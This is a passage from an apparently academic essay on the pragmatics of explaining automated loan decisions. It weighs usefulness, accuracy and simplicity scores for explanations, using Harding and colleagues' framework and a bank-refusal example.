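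One explanation may also have to serve people with different aims. Suppose a regulator must approve a single notice for everyone the bank refuses. Citing race is worth 4 to people who might sue and 0 to people who want to reapply, while citing wealth is worth 0 to the first group and 2 to the second. If 30% might sue, citing wealth has the higher average value, 1.4 to 1.2. If 40% might sue, citing race does, 1.6 to 1.2. Harding and colleagues allow such weighted averages, but here the average depends on comparing one person's gain with another's, and it doesn't show that each notice is useless to one group. If the regulator saw each group's score, she might insist on a notice that gives both reasons.

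A frontier leaves the choice between trade-offs to the people affected, which is more helpful when there are three options than when there are 82, as in Dandl and colleagues' loan example. Separate scores also show what an explanation gives up, whereas a single total can be the same for a long, true explanation and a short, false one. An auditor can check accuracy by querying the model, but she can't check a usefulness score without knowing the asker's goals. Harding and colleagues assume that Bob, the explainer, is fully cooperative and knows the actual situation. But a bank with its own interests could defend a misleading explanation by claiming that customers find it useful.

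### A dispute about explanation or about convenience?

Anyone who knows how much weight to give each goal can combine the scores for accuracy, simplicity and relevance into one formula, so having such a formula doesn't prove that there is only one goal. It is harder to determine whether each goal would still matter if it made no difference to what Alice achieved.

Simplicity probably isn't a separate goal, because readers would have little reason to prefer a short explanation if reading and remembering explanations took no effort. A separate simplicity score is mainly useful to explainers who don't know how much weight to give readers' effort. Relevance is already close to usefulness, and Harding and colleagues' formula measures it better than Watson and Floridi's.

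Accuracy is harder to reduce. In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, a shorter version of their paper, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard acknowledge that scientists ask why-questions without ever facing a concrete decision, and that their theory needs more work to cover such cases. They could count having true beliefs as one of the scientist's goals, but accuracy would then be a goal in its own right. Someone who doesn't plan to act can still object to a false answer. And if a false explanation persuaded Alice to bring a case that she won, it would have helped her, but she still wouldn't know why the bank refused her.
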